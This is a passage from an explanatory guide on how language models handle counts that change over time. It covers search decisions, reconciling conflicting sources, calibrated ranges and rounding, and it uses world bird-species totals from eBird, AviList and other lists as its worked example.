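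How much drift is acceptable depends on the question. An error of 1.3% makes no difference to a child who wants to know roughly how many kinds of bird there are. It matters to a birdwatcher who asks for the exact total on the current eBird list, because a total that is off by 22 species is as wrong as one that is off by 150. For that question, a model should treat any total from before the latest update as out of date, even if the expected drift is small.

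## Looking the number up and reconciling sources

A language model with a search tool can replace a remembered number with a newer one. It has to decide whether a search is worthwhile, and then what to do when the results disagree, as they usually do for an estimate that keeps changing.

### When a search is worth its cost

Searching costs little money. According to *Look It Up* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 for 1,000 searches, and searching cost about one cent per question. That leaves out the cost of processing the extra text and the time the user spends waiting. On the other side is the error that the search might prevent, so a search is worth making if:

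(*e*ₘ − *e*ₛ) × *L* > *c*

Here *e*ₘ is the probability that the remembered answer is wrong for the user's purpose, *e*ₛ is the same probability after a search, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer, and *c* is the loss from the search itself. *e*ₘ depends on how fast the number changes and how exact an answer the user needs.

The same model can reasonably search for one person and not for another. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a search costs one cent and the model remembers the eBird list's total from two updates ago. If a birdwatcher wants the exact current total, searching might cut the chance of error from 95% to 5%, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost the birdwatcher more than about 1.1 cents. If a child wants a rough figure, "about 11,000" might have a 2% chance of being too far off, and a search might halve that. Searching for the child is then worthwhile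 only if an error would cost more than a dollar.

The left side of the formula can also be negative, because a model that trusts poor pages may replace a good remembered figure with a bad one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then declined, while the number of tokens used per correct answer rose from 722 to over 9,000. The models also became worse at recognising questions that had no answer. Looking up a count with a known maintainer should take far fewer than seven searches.

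Models are more likely to overlook a changed fact when a request depends on it without mentioning it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models on people who had recently died or left office. A direct question might ask whether Anne Hidalgo is still mayor of Paris. The matching indirect request asks which mayors of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. The paper used only requests for which the model, without search, had recommended the outdated person all three times.

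With the developers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, median accuracy fell from the direct to the indirect version by 15 points for people who had left office and 27.5 points for people who had died. Most failures involving deaths occurred because the model never checked whether the person was alive. In a version of the test with a common search tool and low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68% of the indirect requests about people who had died. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time.

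Phukan and colleagues conclude that a model should consider both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. A birdwatcher who has seen 5,000 species might ask what share of the world's bird species that is. Both the 11,017 species on eBird's 2023 list and the 11,167 on its 2025 list give 45%, so a model that remembers the older total can skip the search. If the same person wants the total for a museum panel that will hang for years, the model should look up the current number.

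### Why search results can mislead

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) provided some of the early evidence that search helps with changing facts. Their test, FreshQA, has 600 questions in four equal groups: answers that never change, answers that change over several years, answers that change within a year or so, and questions with a false premise. They also developed FreshPrompt, which puts Google results into the model's prompt, each with its source, date, title and a short extract. It sorts the results from oldest to newest, so the newest is closest to the end of the prompt, and adds five worked examples of how to reason from such results to an up-to-date answer.

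The team tested the method on 500 of the questions in April 2023. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6% under strict marking, which gives no credit to a response containing any false or outdated claim. On questions whose answers change within a year, which would include the total of an annual checklist, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 59.2%. More search results also helped, with GPT-4 scoring 61.4% when given one and 77.6% when given fifteen.

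Newer models still benefit from search but make many mistakes with it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on fast-changing questions from FreshQA and questions from two harder tests. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it. Some of these questions were chosen because leading models failed them, so the error rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.

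To find out why the models failed, the team first checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only that evidence, and if it answered correctly, they added the other search results back. If the model then failed, they counted the failure as distraction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often in reasoning after the search than in finding the evidence, and distraction was the main cause.

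*HoH*, an earlier test by Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), measured the effect of a single outdated passage. The team compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model turn each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. They tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. In the results below, every prompt contained one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages. The prompts differed only in whether they also contained a passage with the outdated answer.

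| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model expressed uncertainty. One outdated passage at least tripled the rate of wrong answers for every model, even though the prompt included the current answer, today's date and the date each document was last modified. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. These models are small or old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones, but the distraction that Hu and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 suggests that the problem remains.

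Filtering and sorting by date help only partly. In Ouyang and colleagues' simulated search engine, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions. Favouring newer documents reduced this to 50%, but the share of questions with a current document in the top five also fell, from 87% to 70%. Listing the newest passage first gave Llama 3.1 70B its best results and Qwen 2.5 7B its worst.

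The rule of picking the newest source may also be less reliable than its results on *HoH* suggest. Every outdated passage in that test is an older version of a Wikipedia article, so the newest passage is almost always right. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can pass such a test without resolving any conflict. They built a second test that adds new pages answering a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, and old facts that an unreliable site has republished under a recent date. Both kinds of page appear in search results for the number of bird species.

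### Finding and reading the right source

The most direct approach is to search for the organisation that maintains the number. A query such as "how many bird species are there" tends to return pages written to attract people searching for that phrase, and many of them took their figure from somewhere else. News coverage is useful mainly for identifying the maintainer. For example, Down To Earth's *AviList* names the checklist and its website, so a model can then go to the checklist itself.

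The model should then open the page instead of relying on the short extract in the search results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. Seven model configurations received the same ten search results for each question, always including the correct page. When a model opened no page, its answer was outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. This comparison alone does not prove that reading the page caused the difference, since models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others. But on 50 claims about sport, the open model Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and it opened no page in any of those cases. When the page was already in its prompt, it never endorsed the outdated claim.

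An official source can be out of date too. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched PayPal's website, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article there, but PayPal had changed its CEO in March. eBird's 2023 notice is as official as its 2025 notice, so a model needs to check the list's version and date as well as its publisher.

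Sometimes the search tool supplies an old copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how search services handle web pages, compared a test answer and a control answer about each of 90 public pages. It counted the test answer as stale only if that answer failed to match the page and the control matched. Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, against 3 cases in which only the control was wrong. The results for OpenAI, Google and xAI were inconclusive. For an annual checklist, a copy a few hours old makes no difference most of the year, but it could in the week of an update. If a new version is due and the page still shows the old one, the model can look for the release notice or download the list.

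The model should next check what the number counts. Down To Earth gives five totals for AviList: 11,131 species, 19,879 subspecies, 2,376 genera, 252 families and 46 orders. A model that searches for "kinds of birds" could easily pick the wrong one. The list may also cover only one region or include extinct species, which someone asking how many species are alive today would not want counted.

If two figures still disagree, the model can separate the effect of age from the effect of definition by comparing figures that differ in only one of the two. AviList's 2025 total is 114 species higher than eBird's 2023 total. eBird's own total grew by 150 between those years, and AviList had 36 fewer species than eBird in 2025. The difference of 114 is therefore 150 species of growth minus 36 species of disagreement between the lists. Without eBird's 2025 total, a model might have attributed all 114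 to growth.

### The bird question, result by result

Searches for the number of bird species return a mixture of maintained lists, journalism and copied material. Alongside the AviList and eBird totals, the results include *Toward a Unified List of the World’s Bird Species* (2024), from the Cornell Lab's magazine Living Bird, and *How many bird species in the world?* (2025), from the personal blog BarrytheBirder. They also include an Oman Observer news story, *Number of bird species in the world soars to 18,000*, and an article from the buying-guide site Optics Mag, *How Many Species of Birds Are There in the World?*. Two undated pages, *How Many Bird Species Are There in the World in 2024?* and *How Many Different Species of Birds Are There in the World?*, come from a website run by the shopping company Alibaba.

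| Result | Species | What the figure is | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AviList | 11,131 | Total of version 2025 | Keep, with the version |
| eBird | 11,167 | Total of the 2025 update | Keep, with the version |
| Living Bird | 11,017 and 11,524 | Totals of two lists in mid-2024 | Keep only as history |
| BarrytheBirder | 11,017 and 11,524 | The same totals, repeated in September 2025 | Discard |
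| Oman Observer | About 18,000 | A 2016 estimate using a different definition of species | Keep separately, and cite the study |
| Alibaba, 2024 page | 10,999, 11,156 and 11,390 | Totals attributed to three lists, with no versions or links | Discard |
| Optics Mag | About 10,000 | A rounded figure attributed to "most studies" | Discard |

The blog post shows how an old number can reappear under a new date. Living Bird reported in the summer of 2024 that the Clements Checklist "currently lists 11,017 species", which was correct because the 2023 update was still the latest. BarrytheBirder used almost the same sentence on 21 September 2025, including the word "currently". By then eBird's total had been 11,145 for nearly a year, and AviList had been available for three months. Hobbyists commonly repeat figures from respected magazines, so a model would be wrong to assume that the number was current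 when the post was written.

The Oman Observer result could lead a model to the same mistake. The date it shows, 12 April 2026, is in a website banner that evidently displays the day someone loads the page. A model that simply preferred the newest result would choose this one and answer 18,000. The news agency story under the banner has no date, but it puts most existing checklists at between 9,000 and 10,000 species, well below the totals of recent years, which suggests that it is old. It also names the journal, PLOS ONE, so the figure can be traced to the 2016 study.

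The estimate is still useful. The researchers did not use the biological species concept, so their figure is neither an updated checklist total nor a mistake. *Study Doubles Estimate of World Bird Species*, a press release from the American Museum of Natural History, where two of the researchers worked, refers to a "potential doubling" of the number of species, which is more cautious than the newspaper's "soars to 18,000". A model that mentions the estimate should cite the study and state its definition of a species.

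The exact figures on the Alibaba pages are dangerous because they look reliable. The 2024 page gives 10,999 species for the Clements Checklist, which matches none of that list's totals from 2021 to 2025. The other Alibaba page puts the 2023 Clements total at about 10,800, more than 200 too low. It also describes BirdLife International's count as slightly lower than the others, while the 2024 page gives BirdLife the highest count of the three. The 2024 page also includes the elephant shrew, a mammal, among its examples of reclassification. Its figure of 11,156 for the IOC World Bird List may be right, but the page offers no way to check. A model that copies the first five-digit number it finds could repeat any of these figures.

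Optics Mag's "around 10,000", by contrast, seems cautious because it is round. But it is about 10% below eBird's 2024 total of 11,145, even though the page is labelled "2024 Update". Rounding cannot explain the error, since 11,145 rounds to 11,000.

Even a reliable source can lead a model to cite one list as if it were the only one. Down To Earth describes AviList, which has 11,131 species, as the "first-ever unified global checklist", but eBird published a total of 11,167 later the same year. The gap between lists can be much larger than those 36 species. Living Bird's article gives totals for the Clements list and the one that BirdLife maintains with the *Handbook of the Birds of the World*. They differed by 507 at the same date, which equals about six years of eBird's recent average growth.

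After this sorting, the model has two usable checklist totals and one estimate based on a different definition. It should not describe either total as current, because AviList and eBird have both begun releasing their 2026 versions. It should next open those versions and read the new totals. If it can't, it should give the 2025 figures and say that they are from 2025.

### Matching the answer to the disagreement

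How a model should handle conflicting sources depends on why they conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible relations between search results into five types and describes a suitable response to each. The researchers collected 458 questions, with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators independently classified every set of results and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the outcome. The last column below applies the five types to the bird figures.

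| Relation between the sources | Questions | Suitable response | Bird example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly | 11,131 from both AviList and Down To Earth |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers | 11,131 on AviList and 11,167 on eBird |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally | About 11,000 or about 18,000, depending on the definition of a species |
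| Outdated information | 62 | Use the latest answer | eBird's 11,017 and its later 11,167 |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source | 10,999 for the Clements Checklist |

One example is the number of people who have visited the International Space Station. The search results included 244 as of September 2021, 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024. A response should give 279 with its date and may mention the others as older figures. It should not present the sources as disagreeing, since each number may have been right at the time.

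The team found that Google's short extracts often left out the information needed to tell these types apart. A search for when Toyota "first came" produced extracts giving 1933, 1937 and 1955. These dates looked contradictory, but the full articles showed that they referred to different events in the company's history. This is another reason for a model to open the pages before deciding that two sources disagree.

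With an ordinary prompt, the models gave a suitable kind of response 59% to 68% of the time, according to an automatic judge that agreed with people on 89 of 100 test cases. Telling the models the correct type of conflict between the sources raised this by an average of 24 percentage points. Having a model identify the type itself before answering added 9 points, although the best model identified only 65% of the types correctly. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, this extra step raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36% to 73%, but the combined score for outdated information and misinformation rose only from 74% to 76%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

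The bird question does not fit this scheme neatly, because each question gets a single label and the bird results disagree in several ways at once. If a model labelled the whole question "outdated information", it might discard AviList's total only because eBird published a newer one. If it chose "conflicting opinions", it might present 11,017 and 11,167 as a difference of opinion. It is better to classify each pair of figures separately, remove the outdated and unsupported figures, and then decide how to present the rest.

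This is also why a model should not average the figures. Averaging works when several people measure the same thing independently and their errors fall on both sides of the true value. The average of 11,131, 11,167, 11,017, 10,999, 18,000 and 10,000 is about 12,052, which is not the total of any of these checklists. The 2016 estimate accounts for most of the excess because it uses a different definition of species. Even averaging only the AviList and eBird totals gives 11,149, which is neither list's total.

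Choosing the most common figure is no better, because writers copy from one another. Living Bird and BarrytheBirder both give 11,017, but their agreement adds no evidence if the blogger took the number from the magazine. The figure 18,000 appears in the Oman Observer's story, in BarrytheBirder's post as the low end of a prediction, and in a University of Utah article as the top of a range that starts at 10,000. All three probably come from the same study. A model should therefore count independent sources instead of pages, and combine their figures only if those figures estimate the same quantity.

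## Choosing the range and the rounding

Once a language model has a number, from memory or from a search, it has to decide how precisely to give it. A model asked how many bird species there are could answer "11,167", "about 11,000" or "between 11,100 and 11,600". It should first decide what range of values is plausible, because the number of digits it should give depends on how wide that range is.

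### Getting a range from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a lower and an upper limit that it is 90% sure the true value lies between. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found that ranges contained the correct value more often when the prompt stated the percentage. GPT-5.4's ranges contained it 68.2% of the time when the prompt named no level and 75.3% when it asked for a 90% range. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67.0% and 73.6%.

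Some models give a range unprompted. Asked to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. It also offered to redo the estimate if the user meant the city rather than the metropolitan area. This is a sensible way to answer a question about an estimate that keeps changing, but GPT-5.1 gave no probability that the true number would fall within the range, so nobody can check whether such ranges are right often enough.

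*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a whole probability distribution, which implies a range at every confidence level. For example, a model might describe the bird total as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 11,150 and a standard deviation of 50. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, the implied 90% range is 11,068 to 11,232. The paper also tried asking for percentiles and changing the instructions and the temperature, but none of this made much difference.

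A developer can also ask the model the same question many times, discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the answers, and use the span of the rest as a 90% range. But if every answer is the same outdated figure, the range has no width.

Whichever method produces the ranges, researchers check them by measuring coverage, the share of ranges that contain the reference number:

coverage = ranges that contain the reference number / all ranges

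If a model gives 90% ranges for 200 questions and 180 of the ranges contain the reference number, its coverage is 90%, as it should be. Coverage of 60% means the ranges are too narrow. A model can raise its coverage just by widening its ranges, since a range from zero to a billion contains every published bird total, so researchers usually report coverage alongside a measure that also penalises width, such as the interval score.

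### How often the ranges contain the answer

Models' ranges are usually much too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test built from science competition questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The reference answers and the models' ranges are both given as powers of ten, so the answer for the pennies is 13, meaning 10¹³, or ten trillion. The team used 500 questions for testing.

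On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. The team raised these figures to 85%, 89% and 90% by ignoring GPT-4o mini's stated ranges and calculating new ones from the probabilities it gave to each possible exponent. This is harder to do with a bird total, because a five-digit number may take several tokens and many commercial services do not provide enough of the probabilities.

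Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the plausible values each time it answers, so its range leaves out the extremes. If they are right, a developer could ask for the range many times, then use a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper limits as the ends of the final range. They prove that this would recover the correct range under their theory, but the theory is an assumption.

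The commercial models in FermiEval are small and now old, but larger and newer ones have the same fault. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious. The team calculated the answers from raw survey data so that models could not simply recall them. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2's 20.0% of the time. The wording may explain part of this, because an example prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval", a term statisticians also use to describe the sampling error of a survey. A model that understood it that way would give a narrower range than its own uncertainty requires.

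Qin and Andriushchenko tested somewhat newer models on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the 90% target, at 79.1%. Chance would usually shift a result like this, based on 1,000 questions, by only one or two percentage points, so it doesn't explain the shortfall.

| Test | Models | Level requested | Actual coverage |
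|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

The rows do not show a trend over time, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Within Qin and Andriushchenko's test, however, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. Coverage fell as the true values grew. Most models exceeded 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% when it was over 100,000. A bird total falls between these two ranges. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough.

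Renda and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, and found them overconfident about company finances and health but underconfident about job statistics. The models' estimates were about as good as those based on five random examples of the thing being asked about, such as five job postings. A model's confidence often had little relation to its accuracy.

More recent models also tend to be too sure of single answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models routinely state 90% to 100% confidence but are right far less often. In one part of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 did much better in that part. It gave 97 such answers with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. In the other part, Fable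 5 was mildly overconfident.

### Widening the ranges

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a developer can measure by how much and widen them. Epstein and colleagues used a standard method called conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers and have the model give a range for each, from *L* to *U*.
2. Give each range the score *s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*), where *y* is the right answer. If the range missed the answer, the score is the distance by which it missed. If the answer is inside the range, the score is zero or negative.
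3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable share of misses, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Call the chosen score *q*.
4. For each new question, subtract *q* from the lower limit and add it to the upper limit.

Suppose a developer has nine questions and wants 90% ranges. Then *k* is 9, so *q* is the highest of the nine scores. If the worst range missed by 60, *q* is 60, and a new range of 11,000 to 11,200 becomes 10,940 to 11,260. This works because, if the new question resembles the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any place among the ten. There is therefore a one in ten chance that its score will be the highest and the correct number will fall outside the widened range.

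The method brought FermiEval's 99% ranges to almost exactly 99% coverage, but adding the same amount to every range suits FermiEval only because all its answers are exponents. With ordinary counts, a correction of 60 would barely change a range for the population of Montreal but would make a range for the number of planets useless.

Hobor and colleagues therefore made the correction proportional to the width of each range. They divided the error of each estimate by the width of the model's range, chose *q* from these ratios in much the same way, and then set the new range to:

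estimate ± *q* × original width

This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The value of *q* was usually between 2 and 5, which the paper describes as making the ranges two to five times as wide. Under its formula, they became four to ten times as wide, because the new range extends *q* times the original width on each side of the estimate. If *q* is 2, a stated range of 11,100 to 11,200 with an estimate of 11,150 becomes 10,950 to 11,350.

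Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past questions for each model and subject, but the formula for *k* requires at least 19 to guarantee 95% coverage. With 15 questions, *k* is 16, which is more than the number of scores available.

By a similar calculation, the recent history of the bird list supports at most a 60% range. eBird's last four updates added 82, 111, 128 and 22 species. Adding the smallest and largest of these to the 2025 total gives a range of 11,189 to 11,295 for the next total. If the next change is equally likely to take any of the five places when ranked with these four, it has a three in five chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. A 90% range of this kind would need 19 past updates. Even 60% is doubtful, because three of the four changes came during a review that has now ended.

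### What the tests leave out

None of these tests shows how well a model can put a range around a number it remembers from years ago. FermiEval's answers don't change, and they are too coarse for this purpose because 10,906 and 11,167 are both about 10⁴. *OpenEstimate* and Hobor and colleagues' test are designed to exclude numbers a model could have memorised. Qin and Andriushchenko's questions involve change, but the models could read recent news before answering.

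With a stale number, a model also has to allow for changes that are missing from its training data. A model that learned a total of 11,017 species could do well on all of these tests and still give too narrow a range for the current total, such as 11,010 to 11,025.

Conformal prediction assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, so it does not solve this by itself. If a developer calibrates the ranges on current answers and the model stays in use for two years, the ranges will gradually become too narrow for counts that change. It would be better to calibrate on answers that are as out of date as they will be in use, for instance by comparing a model's figures for annual checklists with the totals published two years after its training cutoff. The developer should also check different kinds of numbers separately. Conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage,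 so ranges could contain the correct number for 99% of populations and 60% of checklist totals and still appear well calibrated overall.

### Accuracy and informativeness

Widening a range makes it more likely to be right but less useful. "Between 5,000 and 50,000 bird species" is safe, but most people learn nothing from it. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and examines it in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that judging estimates only by their calibration overlooks the people who have to use them.

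The trade-off may also explain narrow ranges. An essay that Mandelkern co-wrote argues that people may give ranges that are too narrow because they want to be informative, not because they are overconfident. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave a more detailed answer than their own confidence justified, even though they could give a coarser one. Language models may have picked up the same habit from text that people wrote. That would fit the finding that GPT-5.4 gives better ranges when the prompt specifies 90%, but the tests above cannot distinguish a wish to be informative from overconfidence.

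Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, applied the trade-off to language models. Their test, GRANOLA QA, gives each question several correct answers, ordered from the most to the least specific. For example, someone's birthplace might be Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. A response counts as accurate if it matches any of them, and its informativeness depends on which one it matches:

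informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

Here *i* is the position of the matching answer in the list, starting from 1 for the most specific, and λ sets how quickly the value falls. A wrong answer scores zero.

The team also developed a way to make a model's answers only as specific as its knowledge allows. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model then states what the answers have in common. In one example, ChatGPT gave an economist's date of birth as 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates share the year, which was correct.

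On about 12,000 questions, the smaller of two models answered wrongly 50% of the time with ordinary decoding (choosing the most likely token at each step). The new method reduced this to between 35% and 37% by replacing many wrong answers with correct but less specific ones, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" cut errors about as much, but the model declined to answer about 20% of questions, compared with 7% under the new method. The models were versions of PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023, and the answers were names of people, places and organisations, so the size of the gain may not carry over to counts in current models.

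The same method works on bird totals if the samples differ. The answers 10,906, 11,017 and 11,145 all round to 11,000, so a model that looked for what they have in common could answer "about 11,000". If all the samples were 10,906, the model would give that outdated number without rounding it.

GRANOLA's informativeness formula also shows why the best rounding depends on how the model got its number. The table below scores answers to someone who wants the latest eBird total, using a λ of 0.5 and invented probabilities. An answer's expected score is its informativeness multiplied by its probability of being right.

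| Answer given to the nearest | Informativeness | Chance of being right from memory | Expected score | Chance of being right after a lookup | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single species | 1.00 | 5% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Hundred | 0.61 | 30% | 0.18 | 97% | 0.59 |
| Thousand | 0.37 | 98% | 0.36 | 99% | 0.36 |

Rounding to the nearest thousand is the best choice by a wide margin when the model answers from memory, but the exact number is best after a lookup. The choice of λ also matters, because a birdwatcher who needs the exact total would get almost no value from "about 11,000".

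### How people read exact numbers

Extra digits can also make a model seem more certain than it is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on how models express uncertainty, notes that people usually take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. An answer of 50 is normally acceptable when the true figure is 52, but an answer of 52 can seem misleading when the true figure is 50.

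In a study published in 2014, the psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people treat precision as a sign of confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers in one experiment judged other people's supposed answers to geography questions. Some answers had more digits than others, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that participants thought the people who gave more significant digits were more confident.

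In a second experiment, 163 people guessed product prices in a game. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63. When they chose which of those people would advise them in later rounds, they preferred the ones who had given more precise figures. Someone who sees "10,906 species" may therefore trust it more than "about 11,000", although 10,906 is now further from eBird's 2025 total.

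People do not always respond this way. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), summarising their earlier experiments, write that precision stops influencing people who doubt a speaker's expertise or honesty. Users who distrust chatbots may not be impressed by extra digits.

Precision is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a language model's answer than in a person's. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision was informative even when people had also stated their confidence. A person who half remembers the number of bird species will probably say "ten or eleven thousand", but a model may give all five digits because the number appeared that way in its training text, whether or not it is still right.

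How often models give false precision is unclear. *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper, describes meaningless precision as a common human error that AI systems might avoid, but it does not measure how often AI systems make it. The closest evidence comes from Yona and colleagues, though it concerns names rather than digits. They found that models under ordinary decoding tend to give specific answers even when those answers are wrong.

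Models can also round too much. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested models on investment advice and found that 89% to 97% of the portfolio percentages recommended by GPT-5.4 models were multiples of five. If every whole percentage were equally likely, 20% would be. With web search, the figure fell to 63% to 69%. Investors often use round percentages, so this may not be a mistake, but it suggests that models follow the customs of the text they learned from. Pages about bird checklists contain exact numbers, so models could plausibly give falsely precise answers about changing counts, but no one seems to have measured this directly.

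### A rounding rule

To decide how far to round, a model can estimate the lowest and highest plausible totals, based on how much it expects the number to change and how much lists disagree. It can then use the smallest rounding unit that gives the same result for both.

Suppose a model learned eBird's 2023 total of 11,017 species and is answering two years later. The largest yearly gain it learned is 111, so it might allow for up to 222 more species. Allowing another 40 in either direction for the choice of list gives a range of 10,977 to 11,279. The two ends round to different hundreds, 11,000 and 11,300, but to the same thousand, so the model should answer "about 11,000".

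The published totals support this choice.

| List | Total | Nearest hundred | Nearest thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBird, 2021 | 10,824 | 10,800 | 11,000 |
| eBird, 2022 | 10,906 | 10,900 | 11,000 |
| eBird, 2023 | 11,017 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| eBird, 2024 | 11,145 | 11,100 | 11,000 |
| eBird, 2025 | 11,167 | 11,200 | 11,000 |
| AviList, 2025 | 11,131 | 11,100 | 11,000 |
| BirdLife, mid-2024 | 11,524 | 11,500 | 12,000 |

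The eBird total, rounded to the nearest hundred, changed at every update from 2022 to 2025. The 2025 update added only 22 species, but that took the total past 11,150. The AviList and eBird totals also round to different hundreds that year. All five eBird totals and AviList's are 11,000 when rounded to the nearest thousand.

Rounding the old total of 11,017 to "about 11,000" makes the answer less precise, so it is still true even though it is slightly further from eBird's 2025 total. The rounded number is 167 below that total, while the old one is 150 below it.

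The rule works less well when a total is close to a rounding boundary. BirdLife's 11,524 is only 24 above 11,500, where numbers start to round up to 12,000. "About 12,000" would overstate it by 476 species and make BirdLife's list appear a thousand species longer than eBird's, when the gap in mid-2024 was 507. Rounding to the nearest ten thousand would give 10,000 for every list in the table, which is too low for all of them.

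If BirdLife's list matters to the user, a range is better. The latest totals in the table run from 11,131 to 11,524. Rounding the first down and the second up gives 11,100 to 11,600, which includes all three totals. This range describes how much the lists differ, so a model should not present it as a 90% range for the true number of species. It may also become outdated soon, since BirdLife has been aligning its list with AviList. The range should leave out the 2016 estimate of about 18,000 species. That estimate is based on a different definition of species, and "11,000 to 18,000" would wrongly suggest that experts consider 14,000 a likely total.

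eBird's own list will eventually cause the same difficulty. It needs another 333 species to reach 11,500, which would take about four years at its recent average of 86 a year. More generally, if a total is equally likely to be anywhere between two boundaries, the chance that a change moves the rounded number is:

size of change / rounding unit

When a count changes by less than the rounding unit, the chance that the rounded number changes is the change divided by the unit. A gain of 86 species has an 86% chance of changing a count rounded to the nearest hundred, but only an 8.6% chance of changing one rounded to the nearest thousand. Near a rounding boundary, the model can use a number in between, such as "about 11,500", instead of jumping from 11,000 to 12,000.

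Rounding can make a small count useless. The Greek Super League went from 18 teams to 14, which become 20 and 10 when rounded to the nearest ten. For a count like this, the model should look up the exact number or give the one from its training data with its date.

### When to give the exact number

If a user asks how many species are on the 2025 eBird list, the model should answer 11,167. Rounding to "about 11,000" would leave out information that the model has or could easily find. The model should also give the exact number when someone needs one to cite in an article or on a museum label, because readers should be able to check it against the source. In both cases, the model should name the list and its version.

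Calculations also require exact numbers. Between 2024 and 2025 the eBird total rose from 11,145 to 11,167, a gain of 22 species. If a model rounds both totals before subtracting, it gets a gain of zero when rounding to the nearest thousand and 100 when rounding to the nearest hundred. The model should do the arithmetic with exact totals from the same list and, if necessary, round the result.

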